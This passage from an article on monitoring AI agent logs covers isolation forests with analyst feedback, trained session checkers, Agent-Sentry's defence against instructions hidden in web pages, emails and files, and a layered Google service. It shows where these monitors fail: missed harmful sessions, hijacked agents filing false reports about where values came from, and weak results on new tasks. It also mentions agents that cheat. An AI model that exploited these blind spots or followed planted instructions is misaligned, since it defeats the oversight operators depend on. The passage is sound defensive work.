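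The program adjusts the weights so that the verdicts agree with a cutoff q, the score that separates the top 3% of records from the rest. Each verdict adds a penalty:

- a real anomaly that scores below q adds q − w · z
- a normal record that scores q or more adds w · z − q
- a record on the correct side of the cutoff adds nothing

The program then looks for the weights that minimise 100 times the average penalty for anomalies, plus the average penalty for normal records, plus the squared distance from the original weights. Two further terms, each multiplied by 0.001, compare the records with the previous round's cutoff. The factor of 100 penalises a missed anomaly far more heavily than a false alarm. The squared-distance term keeps a few verdicts from overturning the whole ranking.

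If an analyst marked the shop's first large migration as harmless, the nodes on its path would lose weight and later migrations would rank lower. This would save much of the work of dismissing the same false alarm again, but an unauthorised migration with similar numbers would rank lower too. Verdicts don't change the trees, so they can't make the forest use a column that was constant when the operator fitted it.

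Das and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets with a simulated analyst whose verdicts were always correct. After 60 to 100 verdicts, the method had found at least as many anomalies as the ordinary forest on every dataset, and sometimes twice as many. Updating the weights took under a second after the first verdict and about 40 seconds after the hundredth.

Das, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, raised the budget to 300 verdicts on the smaller datasets. On thyroid data, feedback uncovered up to 250% more anomalies than the unlabelled ranking. They also built a version for data that changes over time, which replaces trees when recent records no longer fit them. On an electricity dataset, this version found 35% of the anomalies after 1,500 verdicts, while reading 1,500 records at random would have found about 5%.

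Feedback worked less well when anomalies were scattered among normal records. In a dataset about yeast proteins, some anomalies of one type formed a small cluster and the rest were scattered. The method found the cluster quickly but then fell behind the ordinary forest. Labelling one scattered anomaly does little to help find the others, and marking a normal record as harmless also lowers the ranking of anomalies near it.

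Agent logs would also supply fewer useful verdicts. Anomalies made up 0.9% to 7% of the records in these datasets. At a precision of 0.7%, an analyst would read about 144 flagged sessions for each harmful one, so nearly all the early verdicts would be "harmless". Because the method presents only the highest-ranked sessions, the analyst may never see harmful sessions that are initially ranked near the bottom.

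Verdicts can also help other detectors. A small set of labels greatly improved three of them in Ma and colleagues' puzzles, but Zavrak's network learned little from about 35 labelled sessions.

### Language models trained to check sessions

An operator with many labelled sessions can train a small language model to read each session in full. *TrajAD* does this with Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. Its dataset of about 63,000 sessions, a tenth of them held out for testing, pairs good sessions with damaged copies. The researchers made each damaged copy by changing one step and having a language model continue from there. Some copies contain a wrong action or a needless loop, and in others the agent carries on after the task has ended or become impossible.

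On the test sessions, the trained model had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. Four untrained models, of similar size or twice as large, had a recall between 28% and 70%. The trained model also identified the exact faulty step in 53.8% of cases, while the others did so in at most 9.1%. This is an advantage over a forest, whose score for a session doesn't show where in the session to look. An analyst can go straight to the faulty step, or the agent can return to the step before it and try again.

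Such a model also works fairly well on new kinds of task. After training on maths, reasoning, coding and web tasks, it detected errors in simulated household tasks almost as well as a model whose training included that kind of task. It was worse at locating the errors, getting the exact location right in 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the other model.

The precision figure, however, comes from data in which half the sessions contain errors. Together with the recall, it implies a false positive rate of roughly 17%. If only 1% of sessions contained errors, about one alarm in twenty would be correct. The training errors are also synthetic, and most are mistakes rather than harmful actions.

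### Patterns of legitimate action, with a reviewer for doubtful cases

Agent-Sentry, a system by Sequeira and colleagues, checks an agent's actions before they run. It is designed to stop instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files from hijacking the agent. For each argument of a tool call, it records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted source or material that an outsider could have written. It then applies up to three checks.

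1. A classifier trained on harmless and attacked sessions estimates the chance that the action is malicious. Below 33% the system allows the action, and from 66% it blocks it.
2. For actions in between, the system looks up values such as account numbers and email addresses in a list from earlier harmless sessions. If the known values come from trusted sources, it allows the action.
3. If doubt remains, a reviewing model compares the action with the user's request.

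Only 3.1% of actions reached the reviewing model. The table compares the system with alternatives on the same large set of recorded sessions. The added time is for a typical session with two actions that need a check.

| Method | Harmless sessions allowed | Attacks blocked | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | 96.4% | 96.8% | 0.07 s |
| Reviewing model alone, tuned instructions | 98.0% | 95.4% | 2.4 s |
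| Reviewing model alone, untuned instructions | 82.0% | 75.5% | – |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | – |

With good instructions, the reviewing model alone did about as well as the full system, so the earlier checks mainly add speed. They also make the result depend less on the wording of those instructions, which changed the share of attacks blocked by 20 percentage points.

New tasks caused many more errors. Sequeira and colleagues fitted the system on their own sessions and tested it on the original tasks of two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless sessions. Users in the older benchmarks often ask the agent to take every detail from a file, as in "pay the bill in this file", so an account number from the file looks much like one an attacker planted. Some of the older tasks also use sequences of tools that were not in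 the classifier's training data.

False positives do more harm here than in a review queue because they interrupt someone's work. If 10 of 100,000 daily sessions were attacks, the system would interrupt about 3,600 harmless sessions a day at the better figures and about 35,600 at the figures for new tasks. The system also relies on the agent's own language model to report where each value came from. It checks some of these reports against the text, but a hijacked agent could still produce false ones that go undetected.

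### A cheap filter in front of a reviewing model

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection picks out unusual sessions for a language model to read. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and lightweight machine-learning models first look for outliers. A reasoning model then examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict. A third layer analyses individual tool calls. The service works on logs after the event, so it doesn't slow the agents down, but it can't stop an action. The overview gives no error rates.

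*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the service was in private preview. The article gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a shop's stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may cause no errors and break no rules, but the pattern is unusual. An isolation forest with a column for calls to that tool could plausibly flag it, and a reviewing model could then assess whether the user had a good reason.

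A filter like this can greatly improve precision. Suppose the operator has a model review the sessions flagged by the forest in the earlier calculation, and this model catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Sessions the model reads | Harmful sessions found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| The 1,007 that the forest flags | 6.3 | 50 | 11% |

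The second row is probably too favourable. It assumes that the model makes no more errors on odd-looking sessions than on others, but odd-looking sessions are likely to be harder to judge. The model also cannot catch the three harmful sessions that the forest missed, because the filter removes them before the model reads anything.

How much the filter saves depends on how long the sessions are. At Sequeira and colleagues' 2.4 seconds per session, reviewing all 100,000 would take about 67 hours of computing a day, or three servers like theirs running around the clock. Reviewing 1,007 would take 40 minutes. A company with that many sessions may be able to afford three servers with two graphics processors each, and in that case the saving doesn't justify a filter that misses 30% of the harmful sessions. But their reviewing model is given only the request, a few recent calls and short excerpts.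 For coding sessions with hundreds of calls, reading every session in full would cost much more, and the filter would be easier to justify.

### A queue, a sample and a daily count

Given these error rates, an isolation forest should not block anything. In the example, automatic blocking would stop 1,000 harmless sessions to prevent 7 harmful ones.

A low score should not clear a session either. Only 3 of the 98,993 unflagged sessions are harmful, so 99.997% are harmless, but this adds little reassurance because 99.99% of all sessions are harmless. Axelsson makes the same point about intrusion detectors. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, regardless of how good the detector is.

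A team can still use the scores to decide what to read first. When harmful sessions are rare, their share of the flagged sessions is roughly their share of the whole log multiplied by the ratio of recall to false positive rate. This ratio is 70 in the worked sum. In the agent tests it was about 9 for tampered screens, between 4 and 6 for Pathak and colleagues' two teams of agents, under 2 for the puzzles and 0.9 for the plans with added steps.

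If a team reads 50 random sessions a day, it will come across a harmful one about every 200 days. Reading 50 flagged sessions a day instead shortens the interval to about three days if flagged sessions are 70 times as likely as random ones to be harmful, and to about three weeks if they are 9 times as likely. These shorter intervals hold only if harmful sessions are spread evenly through the flagged ones.

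The highest scores may all belong to the same kind of session, such as fifty similar migrations. To address this, Das and colleagues, in a later study, chose three varied records from the ten highest-ranked instead of taking the top three. On most datasets the analyst then saw more types of anomaly, and the total number of anomalies found stayed about the same.

Part of the reading time should go to sessions chosen at random, because a forest can rank common misbehaviour as normal. If agents cheat in 10% of sessions, ten random sessions will contain one case on average. If 300 random sessions contain none, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. Random reading can't measure much rarer harm, and the forest is more useful there. (Comparing groups of agents, as Hodoscope does, is another way to look for common misbehaviour.)

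A daily count of high scores can also reveal a sudden change, such as a faulty update that makes many agents reinstall the same package, but only if the operator keeps the forest and the cutoff fixed for some time. A forest refitted every night with a contamination of 0.01 always flags 1% of its training sessions, so the count stays the same. With a fixed cutoff and about 1,000 flags a day, chance alone would usually change the count by about 30 if sessions were independent. A rise to 1,200 would be worth investigating, though a new project could cause it as easily as an attack. Ten harmful sessions would add only about seven flags, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

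Operators can use existing software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting logs and other records from running programs, includes an isolation forest as an optional part of its collector. This *Isolation Forest Processor* learns from recent records and adds scores or tags to new ones as they pass through. It handles logs, metrics and traces, and its support for all three is in alpha, an early stage of development. It can also drop the anomalies it finds, but an operator looking for misbehaviour should leave that option off because it would delete the records an analyst needs to read.

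### How to test the arrangement

Most published tests use familiar tasks or far too many bad sessions, so an operator should test the scoring on the organisation's own logs before relying on it.

1. Fit the forest on an unfiltered log from an earlier period. Test it on later sessions, and include some tasks and tools that the earlier log lacks.
2. Plant harmful sessions at a realistic rate, such as 10 in 100,000, in both periods. Some should look ordinary, and some should be near-copies of one another.
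3. Fix the alarm budget in advance, for example at 50 sessions a day, and count how many of the planted sessions fall within it.
4. Give the same budget to random reading, to a ranking by session length, to a few fixed limits and, if possible, to a reviewing model.

A detector can perform much worse on new tasks and tools, as Agent-Sentry did, so operators should report results on familiar and unfamiliar work separately. A single average would depend on how much of each the test contained.

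The number of harmful sessions found within a fixed review budget measures what reviewers gain, which AUROC does not. Das and colleagues evaluated their methods this way, plotting the share of anomalies found against the number of records read. The budget should be based on staff time, not on the true number of bad records, which Ma and colleagues and the AWS study used to set their cutoffs.

Ten planted sessions are too few for a reliable estimate of recall. If the forest found 7 of them, the true recall could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. Planting 200 at once would narrow the range but would raise the base rate and could cause masking. The operator can instead run 20 rounds, planting ten new sessions and refitting the forest each time. If 140 of the 200 were found, the range would be about 63% to 76%.

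Confirming a very low false positive rate also requires a large test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.007%, an operator would need about 43,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Someone also has to read every flagged session that was not planted before counting it as a false alarm, because a real log may contain misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.
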